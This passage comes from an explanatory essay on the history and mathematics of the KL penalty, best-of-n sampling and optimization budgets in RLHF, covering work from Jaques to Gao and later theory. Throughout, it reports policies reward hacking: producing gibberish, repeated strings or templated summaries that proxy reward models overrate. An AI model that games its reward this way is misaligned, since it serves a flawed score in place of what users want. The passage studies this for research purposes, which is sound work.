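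In ordinary reinforcement learning, this problem partly corrects itself. The model tries the overrated word, gets a lower reward than it estimated, and lowers the estimate. A chatbot learning from a fixed batch can't test its estimates this way. The errors are also largest for words that rarely occur in the batch, so training pushes the chatbot towards the choices with the least data.

The KL penalty works against this by adding two terms to the reward for each word. The term $\ln p(a|s)$ favours words to which the original language model assigns high probability, which are also likely to be in the batch. The term $-\ln\pi(a|s)$ favours variety. Jaques and colleagues also tried replacing the hard maximum with a softer version that inflates the estimates less.

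Selecting overestimates in this way is the regressional effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy, but here the faulty measure is the algorithm's own forecast of future reward. That forecast would be wrong even if the reward captured exactly what users wanted.

The chatbot trained without the penalty also exploited its reward in the experiment. It learned to ask a question every turn and to fill every reply to the 30-token limit, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Human raters scored each chatbot on five seven-point scales. The penalized models averaged between 14.0 and 14.7 points in total, against 10.6 to 11.9 for the others. Compared with the original chatbot, the penalized models drew better reactions from users but no better quality ratings, so by that measure the penalty prevented reinforcement learning from doing damage, but the training did not improve the chatbot.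 The team concluded that KL control may be "particularly necessary" in dialogue, where nobody knows the true reward and exploiting a stand-in can make conversations worse.

In 2019, a proxy argument was a second reason for the KL penalty, and it came from watching a chatbot misbehave. The 65 references again lead to control theory and reinforcement learning, and none of them is formal work on Goodhart's law.

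### Three purposes at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty a few months later. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they were following both of Jaques's papers, and they trained their policy $\pi$ to maximize $r(x,y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$, where $\rho$ is the original language model. But they didn't use Q-learning. Their algorithm, PPO, generates new text throughout training and scores it with the reward model, so it never takes a maximum over 20,000 noisy forecasts from a fixed batch. The main reason that Jaques and colleagues had given in 2019 no longer applied, and Ziegler and colleagues supplied three of their own:

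- The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which keeps the policy's outputs varied.
- It stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid.
- In the two style tasks it is part of the task definition. Labelers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

An experiment in the appendix tested training without the KL penalty. The reward was a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and the policy had to continue passages from novels. It answered different passages with the same string, which began "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier gave this a score of about +8.0, equivalent to 99.97 percent confidence that the text was positive. The team also tried an entropy bonus with no pull towards the original model. The outputs became more varied but were still gibberish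 and scored just as well.

The second run kept only the first purpose, variety, and showed that variety alone was not enough. The experiment can't separate the other two purposes, because gibberish is both incoherent and very unlike the product reviews a classifier learns from.

An accident showed that the KL penalty preserves fluency even when the reward is terrible. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward but still kept the policy close to natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only that, in fluent English.

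Ziegler and colleagues set $\beta$ by hand in some runs, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In others they used a controller that adjusts it after each step $t$. The controller compares the current divergence $D_t$ with the target $D^*$, clips the relative error $e_t$ to between −0.2 and 0.2, and changes $\beta$ in proportion:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \left(1 + \frac{e_t}{10}\right)\beta_t, \qquad e_t = \min\!\left(0.2,\; \max\!\left(-0.2,\; \frac{D_t}{D^*} - 1\right)\right).$$

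Suppose the target KL divergence is 10 nats and the policy has reached 15. The relative error is 0.5, the clip reduces it to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2 percent. If the divergence stays that high, $\beta$ doubles after 35 such steps. At 9 nats the error is −0.1 and $\beta$ falls by 1 percent. The team introduced the controller because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. They did not base it on an estimate of how much optimization the reward model could withstand.

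### How near was the formal work?

Ziegler and colleagues cite no formal Goodhart work directly, but they do cite a paper that draws on it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda by Jan Leike and others, cites the 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards in its discussion of reward hacking. Tom Everitt co-wrote both papers. However, Ziegler and colleagues cite the agenda for its proposals about scaling up human feedback, not in connection with the penalty.

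The agenda wouldn't have led them to the penalty in any case. It lists ten approaches to the problems of learned rewards, including online feedback, side-constraints and uncertainty estimates, but not quantilizing or a KL penalty. Its evidence on reward hacking is an experiment on Atari games, in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned increasing predicted reward while its actual game score collapsed. The recommended remedy is to keep collecting feedback and retraining the reward model.

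Ziegler and colleagues did this too, and their explanation shows where the idea of a valid range came from. They wrote that a policy far from the original model would expose the reward model to a large "distributional shift", meaning it would have to score text unlike its training data. This standard concern in machine learning applies to any predictor, even one that nobody is trying to exploit. It also describes the conditions for the extremal effect, for which Garrabrant's earlier post had recommended regularization. The two lines of thought had led to nearly the same advice, but the paper cites only work from the first.

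### From three reasons to one

Stiennon and colleagues kept the penalty in 2020, with a coefficient of 0.05, and cited Jaques's 2019 paper for it. They kept Ziegler's first two purposes but dropped coherence. Their labelers were choosing the better summary overall, so an incoherent one would presumably lose even without the penalty. They also found that human preference fell under heavy optimization, which gave the second purpose direct experimental support. None of their 73 references is formal Goodhart work, although Leike's agenda appears again.

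Two years later OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The only reason given there for the penalty is "to mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". Keeping what the model had learned before, Jaques's original purpose, now had a separate term in the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big].$$

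This term, with weight $\gamma$, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. The team added it because RLHF had made the model worse on public language benchmarks. The KL penalty evidently hadn't preserved enough of the model's original ability. The paper cites *Corrigibility* (2015), a formal paper from MIRI, so the team had read alignment theory. It cites neither Everitt and colleagues on corrupted rewards nor Manheim and Garrabrant.

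| Year | Paper | Keep what the model learned before | Keep outputs varied | Stay where the scores are reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Jaques and colleagues | Main reason | Main reason | Rewards "cannot be fully trusted" |
| 2019 | Jaques and colleagues | Yes, for realistic language | Yes | Main reason, for value forecasts |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Yes, in the style tasks | Yes | Yes, for the reward model |
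| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Not given | Yes | Yes, for the reward model |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Handled by a separate term | Not given | Only reason given |

Later accounts tend to start from the last row. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) credits Jaques's 2019 paper with the idea and presents the penalty as a fix for models that exploit an imperfect reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also introduces the penalty by saying that the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. Someone who learned the history from these would think that the penalty came from worry about bad proxies.

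### What the best penalized policy looks like

The best policy under the penalty, the original model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, takes only a few lines to derive. For one prompt, the policy maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right].$$

Call the reweighted distribution $\pi^*$, with $Z$ as the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

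Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)} + \beta\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\rho$ and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

Suppose a summarizer can produce a clear summary, a padded one, or a string of gibberish that the reward model badly overrates. The last three columns give the best policy for three values of $\beta$:

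| Output | Original model | Reward | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60% | 1 | 46% | 22% | 0.05% |
| Padded | 39.9% | 2 | 51% | 39% | 0.2% |
| Gibberish | 0.1% | 8 | 3% | 39% | 99.7% |

If $\beta$ is halved twice, the gibberish goes from being rare to making up nearly all outputs. In general, an output that is $k$ times rarer than another under the original model needs $\beta\ln k$ more reward to become equally likely. At the $\beta$ of 0.05 used by Stiennon and colleagues, an output a million times rarer needs only about 0.7 points more, and the reward model predicts that labelers will prefer an output with that lead two times out of three. The penalty therefore gives weak protection at the optimum, though real training runs do better than the formula suggests, partly because they stop before reaching it.

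Ziegler and colleagues used the formula to measure how far their trained policies fell short of the optimum. They drew many continuations from the original model, reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$, and compared the resulting reward with what the trained policies had earned at the same divergence. The gap was still significant after two million training samples, but longer training largely closed it. They gave three reasons for the penalty, and the formula was not among them. Kappen and colleagues had published the same solution a decade earlier, with costs in place of rewards, as the product of the free dynamics and the exponentiated costs.

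### The Bayesian explanation

The penalty was standard by 2022, but Korbak, Perez and Buckley wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that its motivation "is not widely understood". They pointed out that without the penalty, if one output has the highest reward, the best policy produces that output every time. They called this distribution collapse and distinguished it from the problem of a faulty reward, because people wouldn't want a language model that could write only one thing even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly.

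They then read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The original model $\rho$ is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the padded summary has one more point of reward than the clear one, so the evidence multiplies its odds relative to the clear one by $e$, or about 2.7. A larger $\beta$ makes the same reward count as weaker evidence. The rearranged objective above also shows that training minimizes the divergence between the policy and this posterior, a method statisticians call variational inference.

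Korbak and colleagues used this to argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for the problem. They noted that maximizing reward without the KL term makes models degenerate. Generative distributional control, which moves a model towards a target distribution but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable to those of RLHF. They inferred that RLHF succeeds because of the penalty, not the reward maximization. The argument explains well why the penalty preserves fluency and variety. It also fits the failure of Ziegler's entropy bonus, which spread the outputs out without tying them to the original distribution.

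The Bayesian view is much less helpful for dealing with faulty rewards, because it treats the reward as genuine evidence. In the example with $\beta = 1$, a 39 percent chance of gibberish is the correct Bayesian update. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that a reward model is always a proxy and that language models can exploit its errors, but listed this among the limitations of RLHF that their account didn't address. They also admitted that the Bayesian view offers "limited guidance for design choices", including the choice of settings such as $\beta$.

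The mathematics was not new either. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and describes it as a known result in the literature on control as inference, to which Todorov and Kappen had contributed. Korbak and colleagues connected their account to that literature themselves. They added an explanation for people who were already using the penalty, and alignment researchers adopted that explanation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), for example, treats RLHF with a KL penalty as a way of updating a pretrained model on the reward.

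### Which theory was there at the start?

Jaques and colleagues derived their training methods from KL control, a part of control theory, which they cited and named the technique after. That puts KL control at level 2 of the five-level scale, a result cited at adoption alongside other reasons. Level 1 would require that they would have trained differently without it, and their first paper gives reason to doubt that. One of the paper's three variants, which they called the "most naïve" approach, simply added the original model's log-probability to the reward. Listeners rated its melodies about as highly as those from the best variant derived from KL control. OpenAI's teams took the technique from Jaques's papers and gave practical reasons for keeping it.

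Formal Goodhart theory doesn't even reach level 5 in the papers by Jaques, Ziegler and Stiennon, since none of them cites it as background. Researchers may still have absorbed the idea informally. Dario Amodei, who co-authored the Ziegler and Stiennon papers, was the first author of a 2016 paper that Leike's agenda cites on reward hacking, so at least one person involved had thought about bad proxies before 2019. But that doesn't show that the team relied on a theorem about them, and it had closer sources for its second purpose, namely distributional shift and the Atari experiment. The Bayesian account belongs at level 4 because it explained a practice that developers had already adopted. Many kept the practice until the training of reasoning models gave some of them a reason to drop it.

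## How were limits on the amount of optimization set?

Developers who add a KL penalty must still decide how far the policy should move from the reference model. Researchers at OpenAI first approached this by training summarizers to different distances and asking people which ones wrote better summaries. In 2022 they fitted formulas to similar curves of quality against distance. Theorists have since explained parts of the formulas and proposed ways to calculate a limit.

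### Training too far on purpose

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with different KL coefficients against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and had labelers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, labelers' preference for them fell further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

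The paper includes samples from one overoptimized policy, which wrote nearly every summary to the same template. For a post about a broken fridge, it wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with a misspelled plea for help. Its summaries of a post about a roommate's rent and another about old scars ended the same way.

The KL coefficient controlled the distance only loosely. With the same reward model and starting policy, coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving the coefficient multiplied the divergence by five. The team used 0.05 for its final models, which ended at 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion). The team didn't report how it chose 0.05, and the curve came from an earlier reward model than the final ones.

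Stiennon and colleagues cited two empirical precedents for the decline. One was earlier work on summarizers trained to maximize ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, and the other was a robotics project in which learned rewards had failed in a similar way. They also optimized for ROUGE themselves using best-of-$n$, with $n$ up to 2,048. Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with their reward models, which shows that an amount of optimization that is safe for one proxy can be too much for another.

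### Measuring optimization by the number of draws

Best-of-$n$ is easier to study than reinforcement learning because $n$ alone determines how far the selected outputs have moved from the reference model. OpenAI explained the mathematics it used to study best-of-$n$ in *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an April 2022 blog post.

Rank all possible outputs by proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction of the reference model's outputs that score lower than a given one. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of $n$ draws, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1 as $n$ grows. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density for the winning output:

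$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\big[\ln n + (n-1)\ln u\big]\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$ for the winner. With $n=64$, the divergence is $4.159 - 0.984$, or about 3.2 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws, nearly a thousand times as many, so best-of-$n$ is practical only for small amounts of optimization.

The formula assumes that no two draws tie. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that later theoretical work treats it as an upper bound. For example, if a model can write only two summaries, each half the time, best-of-64 almost always returns the better-scoring one. The true divergence is about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.2. The formula is usually close for long answers, because they rarely repeat word for word.

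The post also describes an efficient way to measure true reward at every $n$. Researchers can draw one batch of at least $n$ outputs, judge all of them, and weight each by how often it would win among $n$ outputs chosen from the batch. This avoids running best-of-$n$ many times and judging each winner for every $n$. For example, a batch of four contains six possible pairs. With $n=2$, the top-ranked output wins three pairs, the second wins two, the third wins one and the last wins none, so the weights are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. The same four judgments also give estimates for $n=1$, 3 and 4.

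OpenAI had used best-of-$n$ sampling on a system that answered questions by browsing the web. In *WebGPT* (2021), the team first trained a model to imitate human browsing and answering, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary imitation answers 68 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$ gave little benefit over best-of-$n$ alone.

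The team offered several explanations for this gap, including overoptimization. The reward model was trained mostly on outputs from the imitation model and best-of-$n$, so it may have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Best-of-64 also had 64 chances to browse, and it needed no tuning. The experiment didn't separate these explanations.

However, the team based its choice of $n$ on compute efficiency, not on a theorem about overoptimization or a measured decline in quality. With a fixed amount of inference compute, a developer can use a larger model or sample more answers from a smaller one. The team compared these options and chose best-of-4 for the 760-million-parameter model, best-of-16 for the 13-billion and best-of-64 for the 175-billion. They concluded that some best-of-$n$ sampling is efficient "but not too much".

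For reinforcement learning, OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization it had typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. It described this as its experience so far and hoped that better reward models and training would allow much larger divergences. Stiennon's final summarizers had already ended at 14 and 18 nats, though their reward models were trained on more comparisons than the one used for the overoptimization curve. A developer who adopted 10 nats as a general rule would have been applying a measurement from one group of tasks to others.

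### Fitting a formula to the decline

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold model. For each pair of answers, they always labeled the one it scored higher as preferred. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, kept 10 percent for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the gold reward throughout.

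They used the square root of the KL divergence as their measure of distance, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. With gold reward set to zero at the start, two formulas described the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods. In each, $\alpha$ determines the initial gain and $\beta$ determines how quickly further optimization erodes it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

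Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data. They settled on the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. When they then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, the formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a fit to existing data.

The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Its slope becomes infinite as $d$ approaches zero, so it can't be right near the start of training. The team tried replacing $\ln d$ with $\ln(1+d)$, which removes the problem, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power of $d$, which needed another coefficient. The best fits used a power so small that the curve was close to a logarithm. They kept the logarithm for these practical reasons.

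The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the team could predict the peak gold reward for different sizes. The amount of data also mattered, but its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimization because they started out better, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for the 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion one. If that holds more widely, a developer could measure the limit on a small policy and reuse it on a larger one, although two sizes are weak evidence.

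The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts can look different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers from one run was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At $n = 30{,}000$, the selected answer was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. That is higher than the sponge's score, so the gold model evidently has faults too. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments leave out the gap between the labels and what people actually want.

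### From a curve to a budget

Each formula implies a best distance, where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

If measurements give $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.16$, the best distance is 2.5, which corresponds to a divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 draws.

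| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.92 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.93 |

Best-of-64 gets 92 percent of the possible gain with less than a twentieth of the draws. In this example, a developer who stopped at 64 to save money would hardly need to know where the peak was.

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\ln d$, which gives

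$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^* = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

With $\alpha = 0.625$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best divergence is $e^3$, or about 20 nats, and the peak reward is 1.12. The exponential makes this budget sensitive to measurement error. If the developer overestimates $\alpha$ by 10 percent, the calculated budget rises by about 65 percent, to 33 nats. The same error in the best-of-$n$ formula would raise the budget by only 21 percent. However, the reward curve is flat near its peak, so going to 33 nats instead of 20 lowers the reward by only about 4 percent.

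The team also tested whether a KL penalty changes the curve, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. It didn't, at least with their training settings. Policies trained with different penalties had about the same gold reward at any given divergence. A stronger penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect resembled early stopping. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

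This finding weakens one argument for the penalty, that it steers the policy towards better outputs at a given distance from the reference model. The penalty is still useful, because a run that settles at a safe distance needs less monitoring. PPO also limits how much the policy changes at each step, which slowed the growth of the divergence even without an explicit penalty. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and the team didn't know why.

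### Theory as a test of the curve

Gao and colleagues discussed Goodhart theory after presenting their results, using Manheim and Garrabrant's four effects. They made one of these, the regressional effect, into an equation. Let the proxy score be the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed, the average gold reward of outputs with proxy score $\hat{x}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat{x} - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

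If the gold reward has a variance of 4 and the noise a variance of 1, the fraction is 0.8. An output that scores 3 points above average on the proxy is then 2.4 points above average in gold reward, and one that scores 10 points above is 8 above. The paper proves that nearly the same equation holds when the noise isn't normal but stays within narrow limits.

If this were the only effect, gold reward would never fall as proxy reward rose. In the experiments it did fall, so either the noise broke the equation's assumptions or another effect was involved. The team favoured the extremal effect, in which optimization takes the policy to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. Length bias could be an example of this effect too, if a reward model keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

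They then attributed the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ to the regressional effect, and most of $\beta$ to the extremal effect. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which on this interpretation makes them more robust. The interpretation is plausible, but no experiment in the paper separates the two effects. It also assumes that proxy scores grow roughly in proportion to $d$, but a straight line fitted those scores poorly, and the team couldn't find a satisfactory formula for them.

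The equation ruled out the simplest explanation of overoptimization, but it didn't supply the curve or the location of the peak. Gao and colleagues also noted that their curves looked very similar to those in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work on omitted attributes. They cited Taylor's quantilizers and the paper by Everitt and colleagues among general approaches to overoptimization, but used neither. For the fitted laws, formal Goodhart theory was at level 4 of the five-level scale, meaning that it explained them afterwards. Gao and colleagues hoped that measurements like theirs would also help theorists build better models.

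### What happens when the reward model is retrained?

Developers can also retrain the reward model on new comparisons partway through and then continue. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning formula to this case. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each round covers $d/k$, and adding up the gains gives

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d + \beta\ln k).$$

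Retraining over $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the gold reward. In the example above, with $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 4.48$, four rounds would add about 1.55 to a gold reward of 1.12. Retraining reduces only the part of the loss that $\beta$ represents, which the team had attributed mostly to the extremal effect, so the regressional loss remains.

The formula assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up. Under these assumptions, if each round goes to its own peak, $k$ rounds earn $k$ times the peak reward of one round, so the gains implausibly grow without limit as rounds are added. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could hold only up to some number of rounds, and asked for experiments.

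In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. Overoptimization shrank from round to round as the reward models improved, but the gains faded after about three rounds. The best approach was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restart the policy from the original reference model each round.

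Continuing from the previous round's policy did worst. This is the arrangement the formula describes, with each round adding to the distance already covered. The policy overoptimized in the early rounds and never recovered, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. This isn't a fair test of the formula, though, because Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps in every round with a very weak KL penalty, so they didn't limit each round to a small distance. Their results do undermine the assumption of constant coefficients, since the reward models changed considerably as data accumulated.

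Their divergences were also on a much larger scale, so OpenAI's figure of 10 nats would have been a poor guide for these models. The first-round policy's gold reward collapsed only beyond about 200 nats, and the advantage of using all the comparisons was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

### Reusing the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the fitted law to methods it wasn't designed for, which train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The team used GPT-4's judgments of the outputs in place of gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted "somewhat surprisingly" well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. The team also found that correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence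 and quality but didn't prevent the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

Even when the formula fits well in a new setting, developers still have to measure $\alpha$ and $\beta$ there. Once they have trained policies at enough distances to estimate both, they can usually see the peak without the formula. It saves work mainly when the coefficients carry over, for example from small reward models to large ones.

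### Calculating the best number of draws

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, approached best-of-$n$ without assuming any particular curve. They used the ranking $u$ from the derivation above. If $r(u)$ is the average true reward of outputs at rank $u$, best-of-$n$ earns

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

Suppose that $r(u) = u - u^{100}$. True reward then rises with proxy rank for most outputs but drops to zero at the very top. The integral works out as

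$$f(n) = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+100},$$

which is 0.49 for a single draw, peaks at 0.82 with 10 draws, and is back to 0.49 with 100. With 1,000 draws it is only 0.09. A reward model that is badly wrong about its top few percent of outputs can thus make best-of-100 no better than taking the first answer.

Their main theorem says that $f$ either keeps moving in one direction or turns exactly once. This leaves four possibilities as $n$ grows. True reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. In the second case there is a single best value of $n$, and the developer can find it by solving

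$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. As a counterexample, suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1 percent, and 0 for all others. The expected true reward is 0.61 for best-of-3, 0.05 for best-of-45 and 0.99 for best-of-5,000, so the curve changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if $r(u)$ changes direction at most once. This is a reasonable assumption about a reward model that works well on ordinary outputs and poorly on extreme ones, but a developer would need data to check it.

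The team's algorithm, HedgeTune, solves the equation numerically from a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-$n$, which picks one of the $n$ draws at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$ for proxy score $r$. A small $\lambda$ makes all the draws nearly equally likely to be picked, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-$n$. In a test where the proxy was wrong about only the top 5 percent of 60,000 outputs, the best $\lambda$ gave about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ when $n$ was around 50 or more.

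In a more realistic test, they trained small proxy reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. HedgeTune found the peak in gold reward in cases where that reward peaked and then fell. When the proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was not to optimize at all.

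The method needs true scores before it can give a number. Khalaf and colleagues call this a one-time calibration and suggest getting the scores from a stronger language model or an expensive reward model. A developer who has those scores can also use OpenAI's weighting method to compute the average true reward for each $n$ and pick the $n$ with the highest. Khalaf and colleagues say that when only preference data is available, trying different settings can still find a good one. The theorem's practical contribution is narrower than its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", might suggest. It lets the developer stop searching after one peak, provided the extra condition holds.

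### A budget from the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues came closer to deriving a budget without measuring the curve first. They assumed that the true rewards of different outputs are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a policy's divergence is at most $K$, a standard inequality from information theory limits its gain $\Delta$ in true reward. For any positive $t$,

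$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives the tightest limit, $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A divergence of 2 nats allows at most two standard deviations of improvement, and 8 nats allows at most four. The limit applies even if the reward model is perfect.

This explains why true reward initially rises with the square root of the divergence, as in Gao's formulas. Aouad and colleagues trace the idea to a 2016 paper by Daniel Russo and James Zou on bias in data analysis, so the mathematics was available six years before Gao's experiments. Gao and colleagues didn't cite that paper. They chose the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, and determined the rest empirically.

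A second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ outputs, and the developer has learned nothing about any others. If a fraction $p$ of all outputs is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\ln(1+2pM)$, the data becomes the tighter limit and a larger budget can't raise the ceiling. The advice to let the budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons comes from this result. With 300,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at 13.3 nats if every output is relevant to every prompt ($p = 1$), and at 6.4 nats if one in a thousand is ($p = 0.001$). The paper describes $p$ as a stylized measure of how far comparisons carry over between prompts, and a developer has no direct way to measure it.

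The theory also explains the rise better than the fall. Past the meeting point, the upper limit becomes flat. In the construction used to show that policies can come close to this limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, so extra divergence brings no benefit but does no harm. Real reward models are worse estimates, and their errors cause the decline that Stiennon and Gao measured. A flat limit is a reason not to allow more divergence than the data can support, but it doesn't predict how much true reward would fall if a developer did.

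Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward for $n$ up to 8,192. The peak grew in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, up to a constant, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest proxy (1 would be a perfect fit). A plain $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, but statistical tests favoured the square root for the larger proxies with clean labels.

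These fits support the budget rule only indirectly, because they concern the height of the peak, while a budget depends on the divergence at which the peak occurs. The rule could still help a laboratory that already has a measured budget and is about to collect more data, because the unknown $p$ then cancels out. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

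## Was early stopping taken from theory?

Early stopping is much older than RLHF. In supervised learning, a developer keeps some labelled examples out of training, checks the model on them at intervals, and stops when its error on them begins to rise. In 1998, Lutz Prechelt published a guide to choosing when to stop. Checking the error on held-out examples doesn't detect overoptimization, so RLHF developers watch a measure other than the proxy reward. A stopping rule derived from formal Goodhart theory appeared only in 2023, when RLHF developers were already using such measures.

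### A second reward model

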